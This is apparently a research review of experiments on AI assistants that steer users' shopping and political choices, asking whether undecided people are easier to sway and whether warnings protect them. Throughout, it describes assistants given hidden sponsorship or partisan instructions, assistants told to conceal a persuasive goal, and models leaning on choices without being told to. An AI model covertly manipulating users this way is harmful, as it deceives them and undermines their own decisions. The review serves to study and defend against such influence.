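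| Style | Average fall in confidence in the experts | Approvers who then rejected the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 11.5 points | 60% |
| Warm | 4.0 points | 58% |
| Tailored | 4.4 points | 54% |
| Warm and tailored | 8.2 points | 56% |

The plain assistant reduced confidence more than the warm or the tailored one, but not reliably more than the version that combined both. Style had no detectable effect on decisions. Yazan and colleagues offer several explanations but did not test them. The plain assistant may have seemed cold but competent, which suits a question about flood risk. Praise and personal references may have made people suspect that the assistant was trying to persuade them. Tailoring also added about 21 words of background and analogies to each answer. These additions contained no information about the budget and may have diluted the arguments.

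This seems to conflict with the Princeton experiment, where linking a book to the reader's tastes was associated with more sponsored choices. But personal details may persuade only when they are relevant to the choice. A reader's tastes are a good reason to choose one novel over another, while someone's hobby has no bearing on how much a city should spend on flood risks.

The participants had formed an opinion before they encountered the assistant, but only minutes earlier and from a single expert assessment. The experiment therefore shows how easily people can abandon a view they have just formed, but not whether an engineer, or someone whose own street floods, would have resisted longer.

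### What the experiments recorded beforehand

None of these experiments reports how the effect of steering differed between people with and without a prior preference.

| Experiment | What it recorded about preferences before the conversation | Comparison of people with and without a preference |
|---|---|---|
| *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* | Reading habits and reliance on recommendations, but not whether people had a book in mind | None |
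| Yazan and colleagues | Decision on the budget and confidence in the experts | None, since nobody knew the project |
| Sabour and colleagues | Ratings of all four options, confidence and familiarity with the topic | None, though they tested confidence and familiarity |
| Werner and colleagues | Nothing; they asked after the choice whether people knew the novels | None |
| Tang and Shin | None mentioned in their summary | None mentioned |
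| Zac and Gal | None mentioned in their summary, though they considered shopping experience | None mentioned |

Several teams avoided strong prior preferences because this makes steering easier to detect. Werner and colleagues picked two similar novels by the same author so that few people would have a favourite, and Sabour and colleagues left out brand names for the same reason. But this also removes the people with prior preferences, who are needed for a comparison with those who have none.

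Sabour and colleagues came closest to testing the hypothesis. They scored each decision as 1 if the person moved towards the good option, −1 if they moved to a harmful one and 0 if nothing changed. Neither confidence nor familiarity before the conversation predicted this score for purchases or emotional problems.

This result leaves open whether unsure people are easier to sway, because the analysis combined all three assistants. If unsure people follow any assistant more readily, they would score higher than others with the neutral assistant and lower with the manipulative ones, and the two differences would partly cancel out. The analysis would need to test whether confidence made more difference with a manipulative assistant than with the neutral one, which the published model does not do. Confidence is also an imperfect measure of preference, because someone can be quite sure that two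 trackers are equally good.

The two kinds of decision offer another rough comparison. Before the conversation, people making purchases rated the good option only 0.6 to 0.9 points above the one the manipulative assistants promoted. For emotional problems the gap was 1.1 to 1.4 points, so people leaned more clearly towards the good option. Sabour and colleagues concluded that people were more susceptible when making purchases, because harmful shifts were more common overall in those decisions. But harmful shifts were also more common in purchases when the assistant was neutral. Compared with the neutral assistant, the hidden objective increased harmful shifts by 33 percentage points for purchases and 30 for emotional problems. The group with the clearer leaning was therefore influenced nearly as much. This is evidence against the hypothesis, but it is weak because the two groups faced entirely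 different decisions.

The researchers could learn more from data they already have. Sabour and colleagues could use the initial ratings to separate people who clearly favoured one option from those who rated several about equally, then compare the three assistants within each group. The Princeton researchers could sort their conversations by the reader's first request, since someone who asks for a particular author has a clearer preference than someone who asks for "something good". They would have to allow for gaps in the catalogue, because a request for a particular author could return unrelated books. A reader who then gave up on that author might seem easy to persuade when the catalogue did not have the book they wanted.

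## Experiments on political opinions, by strength of prior view

Political experiments come closer than shopping experiments to testing whether undecided people are easier to sway, because researchers usually ask for people's opinions before the conversation. People who oppose the assistant's position generally shift furthest on an opinion scale. Several tests also found no reliable extra effect on people who know or care little about politics. But opponents have the most room to move on the scale, and a shift in opinion often doesn't change a person's choice. Given this, the results are about equally consistent with undecided people being somewhat easier to sway and with them being no easier to sway.

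### How far AI moves political opinions

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments. In it, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a set position on one of 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after. On average, the conversation raised agreement by 9.4 points compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Talking to a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message by the same model. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

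The models persuaded best when they supplied a lot of information. Hackenburg and colleagues prompted them to use one of eight strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. A prompt that asked for facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a prompt that simply told the model to be as persuasive as it could. Telling the model about the person it was talking to added only about 0.4 points.

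*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders, including 56 elite competitive debaters. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They shifted people's opinions by 8.3 points, compared with about 14 for the AI models. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two studies reliably did better than the AI.

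The AI lost its lead when the researchers limited it to messages of about 50 words and made it wait about 90 seconds before each reply, as the debaters typically did. It then made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Across the 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were. Accurate and inaccurate claims persuaded about equally well, so most people probably did not check them. Making more claims may also have raised the chance of including an argument that mattered to the listener.

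When the researchers contacted people again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable.

These models argued openly for their positions, so the experiments measure persuasion in general more than covert influence. They are still useful because they show how the effect depends on people's prior views.

### Why opponents seem to move furthest

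In the 2025 experiments, people who initially disagreed with the model's position moved by 15.2 points, compared with an average of 9.4. This difference doesn't show that opponents are the most susceptible or that having no view offers some protection.

Suppose an assistant argues for a new tram line, and everyone who talks to it moves a fifth of the way from their current opinion to full support, which is 100 on the scale:

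| Opinion before | Opinion after | Shift | Vote on the tram line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 28 | 18 points | No, before and after |
| 50 | 60 | 10 points | Undecided before, yes after |
| 90 | 92 | 2 points | Yes, before and after |

The opponent shifts by nearly twice as many points as the undecided person, even though the assistant has the same proportional effect on both. The supporter shifts by only 2 points because of a ceiling effect. Yet of the three, only the undecided person changes their vote. Opponents who start above 37.5 would also end up on the "yes" side, but firmer opponents would not.

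Opponents can shift furthest even when undecided people are much more susceptible. If the person at 50 moved a third of the way instead of a fifth, they would gain 17 points, still less than the opponent's 18. A fairer measure of susceptibility divides each person's shift by the distance they could have moved. In the Bayesian model, that share depends only on how sure the person is relative to the weight they give the message.

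If all participants started near 50 on average and those who disagreed started near 25, the one-fifth rule would give shifts of 10 and 15 points respectively, roughly matching the 2025 results. The two averages are therefore consistent with opponents being no more suggestible than anyone else.

*Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) reports an experiment on investments that corrected for how far each person could move towards the assistant's view. The researchers asked 240 American investors to rank the shares of three unnamed drug companies, all reasonable choices. An assistant then argued for a ranking that the researchers had assigned in advance, and the investors ranked the shares again. Those whose first ranking differed most from the assistant's moved furthest towards it. But when the researchers divided this movement by the available distance, the starting position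 no longer mattered. The data were about five times as likely if the starting position and the adjusted movement were unrelated as if they were related.

The investors who started furthest from the advice also judged it less correct than others did, but they still moved towards it. A user's opinion of an answer is therefore a poor predictor of whether it will influence them.

Personal details had a larger effect in this experiment than in the political conversations. When the assistant fitted its arguments to investors' circumstances and values, 59% of them changed their ranking, compared with 35% when it did not. Matching their communication style made no reliable difference. This fits the book and flood-barrier experiments, which suggested that personal details persuade only when they are relevant to the decision.

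*The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern from an experiment with 616 people in Britain. Participants first rated their view of feminism on a scale from 0 (it had not gone far enough) to 10 (it had gone too far). Some then talked aloud for about ten minutes to a GPT-4o assistant instructed to defend one of these views, others talked to one with no assigned view, and a control group recorded their own thoughts without an assistant.

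The assistant that defended "not far enough" moved opinions about 1 point towards that end compared with the control group. People moved an extra 0.25 points for each point closer to "too far" they had started, which is the slope that would result if everyone had moved a quarter of the way to 0. The assistant that defended "too far" moved people by only 0.4 points, and starting position made no detectable difference. This also fits a proportional rule, because when the overall effect is so small, the differences between people with different starting positions are even smaller.

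In the 2026 contest between humans and AI, 48% of the people who initially opposed the AI's position supported it after the conversation, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to human persuaders. An average shift of 14 points would not take someone from 10 to past 50, so probably either many of these opponents were mild or some people moved much further than the average. Someone who opposes a policy at 45 on the scale still counts as undecided.

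### Strong views on a ballot measure

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to directly comparing people with strong and weak views. About 500 people rated their support for a Massachusetts ballot measure that would have legalised and regulated some psychedelic drugs. The researchers divided them into strong opponents, strong supporters and everyone in between. They compared a control group with people with strong views who had heard an AI argue the opposite case. For people in between, they compared an AI that argued for a "yes" vote with one that argued for a "no" vote.

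| Group | People | Comparison | Difference in support, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong opponents | 99 | AI for "yes" against control | 14.8 points higher |
| In between | 193 | AI for "yes" against AI for "no" | 22.7 points higher |
| Strong supporters | 209 | AI for "no" against control | 5.6 points lower |

The middle group appears to have moved furthest because its figure combines two pushes, one up and one down, which each averaged about 11 points. The two groups with strong views moved by 10 points on average, so strong views gave little protection when measured in points.

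The answer changes if movement is measured as a share of the available distance. Suppose the strong opponents started at 10 and the strong supporters at 90, so each group could move 90 points. The opponents then moved 16% of the way and the supporters 6%, an average of 11%. For the middle group, the gap is between people moved up and people moved down. If both move the same percentage of the way, the gap in points equals that percentage, wherever they start. For example, moving 20% of the way takes someone at 50 to 60 or 40, and someone at 30 to 44 or 24, a gap of 20 points in each case. The middle group's gap of 22.7 points therefore corresponds to about 23% of the way, twice the average for people with strong views.

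This apparent support for the hypothesis is fragile. Lin and colleagues also asked whether psychedelics should be legal, which is nearly the same question. On that question, the same calculation gives 16% for the middle group and 12% for those with strong views, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The calculation also relies on assumed starting points, and the margin of error for the 99 strong opponents runs from 6 to 24 points. Finally, not everyone in the middle group is undecided, since it includes people with clear but moderate leanings, such as a person at 70 on the scale.

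### Candidates and turnout

Lin and colleagues ran larger experiments on the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. An AI argued for one of the two leading candidates, and people rated their preference between the two on a scale from 0 to 100. In the United States, the preferences of people who talked to an AI supporting one candidate ended up 2.9 points apart from those of people who talked to an AI supporting the other. In Canada the gap was 10 points, perhaps because fewer people there had firm views about the candidates. That gap shrank by more than half when the researchers told the AI to avoid facts and evidence.

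Attitudes changed mostly among people who had favoured the other candidate, as the one-fifth rule predicts. The gap between the two AIs hardly depended on whom people had initially preferred. It grew slightly towards one end of the scale in the United States and did not vary detectably in Canada. The rule predicts this too, because supporters of either candidate have a long way to move in one direction and a short way in the other, and the two distances add up to the same total.

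This result is weak evidence about undecided voters, because the analysis tested whether the effect rose or fell steadily from one candidate's supporters to the other's. If the effect were largest in the middle and equally small at both ends, a straight line through the data would be flat, and the analysis would miss the difference. The researchers also classed all 2,306 American participants as supporters of either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, so there was no separate undecided group.

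An exploratory analysis looked for traits that predicted a larger effect. In Canada, the most important trait was trust in AI, with larger effects on people who trusted it more. In Poland, it was age, with smaller effects on older people. Initial preference and interest in politics were also candidates, but neither was the most important trait in either country.

Turnout shows a ceiling effect more clearly. An AI can help a candidate by winning over opponents or by making supporters more likely to vote. In the American experiment, it raised supporters' stated likelihood of voting by about 2 points compared with an AI that argued for the other side. More than half of the participants had already put their likelihood at 100%, so theirs could not rise. Among those who were less certain, the effect was 4 points for Trump supporters and 5 for Harris supporters, compared with less than 1 point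 among supporters who were already certain.

These hesitant supporters already preferred the candidate but were unsure whether to vote. A person can therefore have a settled view on one question but not on another, and an AI can influence the undecided one without changing the settled view.

The Canadian results show how easily this kind of comparison can mislead. Supporters who were less than certain to vote rated their likelihood about 5 points higher after talking to an AI that backed their candidate. But among all supporters, talking to that AI produced no significant gain compared with hearing the case for the opponent. Some of the 5 points probably came from error in the first answer. If someone who always votes answers 80% the first time out of carelessness, their second answer will tend to be higher, whatever the AI says. For the same reason, ratings fell by about 1 point among Mark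 Carney's supporters who started at 100%.

Lin and colleagues also asked people how they would vote. Among Americans who talked to the AI that favoured Harris, the share who said they would vote for her rose by 2.1 percentage points, and this time the rise did not differ significantly between her supporters and Trump's. The researchers suggest that the AI converted some opponents and persuaded some hesitant supporters to vote, with similar gains from each. The effects were larger elsewhere. In Canada, the share voting for a candidate was 8 to 10 points higher among people who had talked to that candidate's AI than among those who had talked to the rival's.

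### People who know or care little

*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment on topics that few people had considered, whereas most people already have an opinion about a presidential candidate. The topics included covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage, and the Lacey Act of 1900, a wildlife law. The 299 participants, about half Democrats and half Republicans, talked to a version of GPT-3.5 with hidden liberal instructions, hidden conservative ones or neither. Nobody told them that the model might be biased, which makes this a better test of covert influence than the experiments in which the model argued openly.

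Many participants seemed unfamiliar with the topic. About 81% began by asking what it was, and only about 6% asked for the model's opinion. The biased models still influenced them. On topics that conservatives usually favour, Democrats who used the conservative model had about 2.7 times the odds of moving further in the conservative direction as those who used the neutral model. The liberal model moved both parties in the liberal direction. The conservative model had no detectable further effect on Republicans, probably because they already agreed with it and had little room to move.

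When Fisher and colleagues looked only at people who had known nothing about the topics, the results did not change. This shows that a biased model can shape an opinion while someone is first forming it, but not whether uninformed people are easier to influence than informed ones. People who had never heard of covenant marriage may still have had relevant values. A religious conservative, for example, might lean towards it after a one-sentence explanation.

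In a second task, participants divided a city's budget between education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. Nearly everyone could have had some idea of what they wanted. Democrats who talked to the conservative model cut education's share of the budget by 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal model raised education's share by 5.0 points and cut public safety's by 6.6. So hidden bias can influence people even on familiar subjects, although they could adjust a budget by a few points without giving up any principle.

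*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) directly tested whether some people are easier to influence. In the current version of the experiment, 1,523 Americans considered proposals on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. For each topic, they were randomly assigned either no conversation or a three-minute conversation with a model that was neutral, had hidden instructions to argue for one side, or had no instructions to take a side. They then said whether they supported the proposal. Hidden instructions moved answers by more than 10 percentage points compared with uninstructed conversations.

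The researchers preregistered five traits that might affect how receptive people were: political interest, how widely they followed the news, familiarity with language models, trust in them, and belief in their neutrality. None made a reliable difference. These results don't support Zaller's model, which predicts that the least informed people will change their opinions most once everyone receives the message.

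But the estimates are too uncertain to rule out a moderate difference between more and less interested people. Less interested people appeared to shift their opinions more when the models argued for a side (p = 0.049), but the estimate was in the opposite direction when the models had no side. Neither result was significant after correction for the number of traits tested, and Aldahoul and colleagues sensibly treat both as noise.

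The experiment also did not record what people thought about each proposal beforehand. Political interest is only a rough substitute, since someone who ignores the news may still be certain about gun control. The results therefore apply directly to people uninterested in politics, but only indirectly to undecided people.

Aldahoul and colleagues also found that people moved about 6 percentage points less when the model argued against their own party. This seems to contradict the experiments in which opponents moved furthest. One reason may be that participants could only answer support or oppose, so a firm opponent who softened from 10 to 28 would count as unmoved. That probably doesn't explain all of it, because the effect was also smaller when measured in odds, which partly adjust for starting far from an even split. The researchers had predicted no such difference and ask for a replication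 before anyone relies on it.

Two other experiments give weak evidence that knowledge protects people. In the contest between AI and human persuaders, the AI's lead was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. This difference was statistically reliable, but it could have arisen because the human persuaders did worse with people who knew less. In the investment experiment, 52% of the less experienced investors changed their rankings, compared with 39% of the more experienced. The less experienced investors also felt more influenced. The difference in rankings was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

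### Assistants with no side to argue

These effects come mainly from assistants instructed to take a side. An ordinary assistant might also influence opinions without anyone intending it, by raising some considerations more often than others. This could still be covert influence, though not steering. The experiments have produced conflicting results on whether it happens.

Aldahoul and colleagues found that talking to models without instructions did not move people towards the models' side. They had measured the political leanings of 43 models on survey questions and chosen the most liberal and most conservative ones for each topic. The estimated effect was −0.2 percentage points, and its margin of error excluded the smallest effect that the researchers had decided in advance would matter.

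Frantzi and colleagues found that the voice assistant with no assigned view moved opinions 0.37 points towards "not far enough" on the 11-point scale, relative to those of people who recorded their own thoughts. The shift was again larger among those who had initially disagreed with that position.

*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) measured changes in people's values. The researchers asked 200 American adults to advise strangers on real dilemmas. Some first discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, instructed to help them think without recommending anything. The others read a fixed list of AI-written considerations. Afterwards, those who had talked to a model gave more weight to personal interests, such as success, relative to obligations to other people. By the next dilemma, which everyone handled without AI, the difference had almost disappeared.

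In Fisher and colleagues' experiment, both Democrats and Republicans became more liberal on the topics that liberals usually favour even after talking to the neutral model. The experiment had no group without a conversation, so learning about a topic such as multifamily housing from any source might have the same effect.

| Experiment | Conversation | Compared with | What the researchers measured | Shift |
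|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aldahoul and colleagues | 3 minutes, typed | No conversation or a balanced one | Support or opposition, once | None detected |
| Frantzi and colleagues | About 10 minutes, spoken | Recording one's own views | One opinion, before and after | 0.37 points out of 10 |
| Rahman, Sadek and Desai | Up to 10 minutes | Reading AI-written considerations | Priorities among values | Towards personal interests, briefly |
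| Fisher and colleagues | At least 3 messages, typed | Opinion before the conversation | Opinion on obscure topics | Liberal, on some topics |

The most important difference is probably what counted as movement. Aldahoul and colleagues looked for movement towards the side that each model had taken on survey questions, but a model's survey answers may be a poor guide to what it says in conversation. Only 50% of the conversations with uninstructed models ended on the expected side, compared with 60% when the models were told to argue for it. If the models did not consistently favour a side, people had little to move towards. The result is reassuring about those models on those topics, but it does not show that people would resist an assistant whose answers leaned consistently.

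Frantzi and colleagues tested for opinion change in either direction, and GPT-4o may well have leaned toward "not far enough" on feminism. When it had to defend that position, it gave evidence in 98% of conversations and usually engaged with people's reasons, but it hedged and changed the subject more often when it had to defend "too far". The longer conversations and finer scale would also have made a small shift easier to detect. A change of 0.37 points would alter few people's answers to a question that allowed only support or opposition.

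A less worrying explanation for the voice result is that some people may have moved towards the answer that felt more socially acceptable after ten minutes of discussing feminism aloud with a polite listener. Frantzi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish this from a real change of mind. They also tested only one topic and one model, which is no longer available.

The study of values is the hardest to apply to political opinions. A person who briefly gives more weight to personal success may not change their mind about any policy, and the advice that participants wrote did not become detectably more alike. But the comparison was demanding because the control group also read considerations from AI, so the shift came from something about the conversation itself. Even a brief shift in priorities could influence a user who is torn between two options, such as taking a better job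 or staying near their family.

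## Whether people notice, and whether warnings help

Many people in the experiments with hidden sponsors did not notice the promotion. The evidence on whether warning people helps is conflicting. In two sets of political experiments from 2026, a warning reduced the effect of a persuasive assistant by roughly half. In experiments with software that completes people's sentences, warnings made no difference. None of these studies reports whether a warning protects undecided people as well as decided ones.

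### Recognising an attempt to persuade

Friestad and Wright (1994) argued in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* that theories of persuasion had left out what ordinary people know about persuaders. Consumers form ideas about what marketers want and how they try to get it, and use these ideas to defend themselves. Recognising a tactic changes what it means to them. For example, a shopper who recognises a salesman's compliment as a sales tactic may think less of both the product and the salesman.

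Isaac and Calder note in *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research* (2025) that persuasion knowledge covers both tactics and motives. Ben may know the tactics from years of shopping, but he has no reason to look for them if he thinks the assistant is a neutral adviser.

A warning can reveal the motive behind a message. Wood and Quinn (2003), in *Forewarned and forearmed*, combined the results of earlier experiments and found that warned people generally resisted a message once they had heard it. Before hearing it, they resisted on topics that mattered to them, but on less involving topics they moved towards the position they expected to hear.

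### Nothing to compare the answer with

Ben may notice less than Ana because he has nothing to compare a slanted answer with. If that is right, people should notice slant mainly when it contradicts what they already think.

The closest evidence comes from *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), an experiment in which 1,506 Americans wrote a short post about whether social media is good for society. About 1,000 had a writing assistant that suggested text arguing for one side. 10% of participants noticed that the suggestions were unbalanced when the assistant took the side they already favoured, compared with 30% when it took the opposite side. More than half of those whose assistant took the opposite side still called its suggestions balanced and reasonable.

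A contrary opinion therefore seems to help people notice slant, but the researchers gave no separate figure for undecided people. The gap between 10% and 30% may also be larger than the true difference. The researchers used a single question to ask whether the suggestions were "balanced and reasonable", so some opponents may have objected simply because they disagreed. They also asked for people's earlier opinions only at the end, to avoid committing them to a view before they wrote. Someone the assistant had persuaded might misremember having always agreed with it, and would probably also call it balanced.

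People who disagreed with the assistant noticed its slant more often, but only about 20% of them thought it had inspired or changed their argument, compared with 34% of those who agreed with it. This may be because people who disagreed accepted fewer of its suggestions.

The idea that undecided people notice bias less often remains a conjecture, and the search experiments offer weak evidence against it. Indian voters who knew the candidates noticed biased rankings less often than Americans who had barely heard of the candidates in their experiment.

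### Suggestions that finish the sentence

Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues studied writing assistants further in *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*, published in Science Advances in March 2026. Their two experiments had 2,582 participants in total (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*).

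In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. Some wrote without help. Others saw suggestions of about 24 words from an AI assistant that favoured testing, which they could accept by pressing a key. Afterwards, they favoured testing by nearly half a point more on a five-point scale than people who wrote alone. The shift occurred even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggestions. A third group read the assistant's arguments as a list before writing, and their opinions shifted less. Something about writing alongside the suggestions therefore added to the effect of the arguments.

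In the second experiment, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The researchers had asked for their opinions weeks earlier. Their opinions again moved towards the assistant's suggestions, while the control group's did not. Some participants learned before writing that the assistant was biased, and others learned it immediately afterwards, but neither message reduced the shift. Most people called the assistant reasonable and balanced and denied that it had influenced them.

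Because the researchers recorded opinions so far in advance, the second experiment is well suited to comparing undecided and decided people. Dolan reports only the overall shift. Williams-Ceci mentions three possible explanations for it, and they imply different answers:

- **Discomfort.** People may adjust their opinion to match what they have written. Opponents should then move most, because they are the ones who have written something they don't believe.
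- **Self-observation.** People may infer their opinion from their own essay. Those without a settled opinion should then move most, because they have little else to go on.
- **Memory.** The suggested arguments may come to mind more easily afterwards. As in Zaller's model, this should matter most to people who have few other considerations in mind.

The researchers did not design the experiments to distinguish between these explanations.

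### Telling people what the assistant is trying to do

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required companies to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI system. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested whether this disclosure protects people from persuasion. In the week before the rule took effect, 1,500 British adults each discussed one of 60 policies with an assistant instructed to persuade them with facts and conceal that goal.

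One group saw no label. A second saw a card and a banner saying that they were talking to an AI chatbot. A third saw the same card with the assistant's goal, the position it would defend and its instructions added, along with a banner throughout the conversation saying that the assistant was "instructed to change your opinion".

Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label, 13.1 points with the AI label and 6.3 points when people were told the chatbot's goal. The AI label gave people little new information, since 98% of those who saw no label already knew they were talking to a chatbot. Many of them also suspected it was trying to persuade them, and their awareness of this averaged 4.6 on a scale from 1 to 7. Disclosing the goal raised the average to about 5.2.

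People who were told the assistant's goal looked for flaws in its arguments more often than those who saw no label, and more of them openly disagreed during the conversation (15.5% compared with 7%). They also found the assistant more manipulative, but were not detectably angrier. About a fifth of them could not correctly recall the disclosure afterwards. Adjusting for this, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimate that the disclosure reduced persuasion by 8.6 points among people who took it in.

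Rauchfleisch and Jungherr chose issues on which AI had previously been persuasive, so the shifts are probably larger than they would be on a typical issue. But disclosing the goal had an estimated benefit on all 60 issues. The experiment can't show which part of the disclosure mattered, because people learned about the goal, the method and the concealment instruction at the same time.

### A general warning

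A company that hides a sponsorship deal is unlikely to disclose it in a warning. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a message that does not depend on the company's honesty. The message explained that language models can have motives beyond accuracy, that people can prompt them to persuade, and that the models may emphasise one side of an issue.

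Warnings reduced the change in people's opinions by 48% across two experiments, with a margin of error from 37% to 60%. In the first, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with an AI model. In the second, 1,216 discussed one of 15 political questions, and some were also told which side the model would take. The general warning alone reduced the change by 46%, and naming the model's side made no detectable difference.

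The reduction looks smaller when measured in points. It averaged 2.1 points out of 100, compared with an average shift of 8.4 points without a warning, which suggests that warnings cut the shift by about a quarter. The two calculations weight the topics and experiments differently, so the true figure is less certain than the margin of error implies.

On the other hand, some of the shift may come from error in people's first answers, as in the Canadian election experiment, because the model argued against almost everyone's initial opinion. A warning can't prevent that part of the shift, so it may have prevented a larger share of the real persuasion than the percentages suggest.

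### Playing the part of a language model

Fan, Ge and colleagues (*Train Yourself as an LLM*, 2026) tried teaching people how AI works. About half of their 274 American participants played a roughly 15-minute game in which they acted as a language model in training. They predicted the next word, imitated sample answers and chose between responses to earn a reward. Some examples showed how models use emotional appeals and personal details to persuade. The other participants watched an 11-minute video about the history of AI.

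Everyone then talked to an assistant that asked for a charitable donation, tried to get money from them for no specific cause, or recommended hotels in New York. The assistants persuaded 59.4% of people who had watched the video and 48.2% of those who had played the game. This difference was only just statistically significant, and no participant had to spend real money.

The hotel task most resembles Ben's situation, because the system promoted certain hotels as "Featured". After the video, 60.0% of people chose a promoted hotel, compared with 44.7% after the game. With only 92 people in this task, the 15-point difference could easily be due to chance. Fan and colleagues did not record whether anyone already preferred one of the hotels.

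It is unclear why the game helped players resist the assistant. The game raised players' ratings of their own understanding of AI, but those ratings did not predict who resisted. Players were no more confident than non-players that they could recognise or prevent AI's influence on their decisions. In the hotel task, they rated the assistant as more truthful and more persuasive than non-players did, even though fewer of them followed it.

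### Why some warnings fail

| Experiment | What people learned | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | The assistant is biased | Writing an essay | No reduction |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | This is an AI | Political conversation | No reduction |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | This is an AI with instructions to change your opinion | Political conversation | Shift fell by about half |
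| Orchinik and Rand | AI models can have motives and may be one-sided | Political conversation | Shift fell by about half |
| Fan and colleagues | How developers train a model, and how it can persuade | Donations, payments and hotels | Share persuaded fell from 59% to 48% |

In the political conversations, the important difference seems to be whether the message mentioned persuasion. People already knew they were talking to an AI, so a label saying so gave them no new reason to be suspicious. A general reminder that models can have motives apparently did give them a reason, even without details about the model they were using.

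This can't explain the autocomplete results, because those participants were told about the bias. The difference is more likely due to the task, since someone in a conversation can read an argument and think of a reply, while someone accepting suggestions is helping to write the argument. *Reactive Writers* (2026) found that people using an opinionated writing assistant shifted from recalling their own ideas to evaluating and developing the assistant's. A warned writer may distrust the suggestions but still think mainly about the points in them.

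Williams-Ceci suggests warnings might need to appear alongside the suggestions. But Orchinik and Rand gave their warning before the conversation and it still worked, so timing can't be the whole explanation. The experiments also used different models, topics and wordings, and none tested the same warning in both a conversation and a writing task.

Warnings may also be less effective in shopping than in politics. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, an advance warning and "Sponsored" labels did not significantly reduce how often people chose sponsored books. This fits earlier research reviewed in *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), in which disclosure often changed how people judged AI content more readily than what they selected or shared.

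One possible reason is that people can't argue back without knowing something about the subject. Ben may not be able to think of an objection to a watch, though most people can think of one to a housing policy. Yet warnings on the mock search engine did help people who knew little about British politics, perhaps because they could open pages that favoured the other candidate. In a chat, the assistant that recommends a watch also describes the alternatives, so if Ben became suspicious, he would have to look elsewhere for a fair account of them.

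### Do warnings protect undecided people?

The search experiments show that warnings can help people without firm opinions, but they included no group with firm opinions for comparison. The 2026 experiments included both groups but did not report how much the warning reduced persuasion in each.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found no evidence that the effect of disclosing the goal depended on people's initial support for the policy, but they tested this for anger and counterarguing, not for persuasion. Their analysis, like Lin and colleagues' analysis of the presidential election, could also miss an effect that occurs only among people in the middle. They could run a better test with their existing data, because they asked everyone beforehand how confident they were and how important the issue was.

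Orchinik and Rand may be even closer to showing whether warnings help people near the middle less than people who oppose the model's side. In their second experiment, people whose initial opinions were between 40 and 60 heard a case for a randomly chosen side, while everyone else heard the case against their own view. If opinions are scored by closeness to the model's side, all the opponents fall below 40 and the people near the middle fall between 40 and 60. The analysis let the warning's effect vary along this scale, so it could show any such difference, but the paper reports only the average effect.

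Older research gives some reason to think warnings could help. In one experiment, people who considered an issue important resisted a persuasive message with or without a warning. Those who considered it unimportant resisted most when they had a warning and two minutes to prepare. This may not apply to users without prior preferences, because someone can care little about an issue and still have a preference. An assistant also usually answers within seconds, which leaves less time to prepare.

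Even a proper comparison could give different answers depending on whether it measures a warning's effect in points or as a proportion. In the Bayesian example, the assistant's answer raised Ben's rating of the watch by 15 points, and raised the rating of a runner who was nine times as sure by 3. If a warning halves the weight both runners give to the answer, the rises shrink to 10 and 1.6 points. The warning therefore reduces the effect on Ben by 5 points, or a third, and the effect on the other runner by 1.4 points, or nearly half.

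A warning could also make undecided people ignore good advice. Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in general trust in AI, but the assistants in all three studies were trying to persuade or promote something, so the studies can't show whether warned people also give less weight to an honest recommendation. Ana already knows what she wants, so she would lose little by ignoring one, but Ben would lose the help he came for.

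## What assistants in use recommend, and what their users then do

Most of the assistants in the experiments so far were instructed to promote a product or argue for a position, but assistants can lean towards particular options without being told to, even when a user asks for a neutral choice. People also seem to act on what assistants recommend. In browsing records, they looked up a brand more often after an assistant recommended it, although the recommendation may not have been the cause. Hidden political arguments had almost no effect over eight weeks of ordinary use. This is only partly reassuring about people like Ben, who have already raised the subject by asking for advice.

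### When a user asks for a random pick

A user who would be equally happy to go hiking or visit a museum might ask an assistant to choose at random. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can do this fairly. They first asked models how much they liked various leisure activities, then, in separate conversations, asked them to pick randomly between two activities for a user who needed a tiebreaker.

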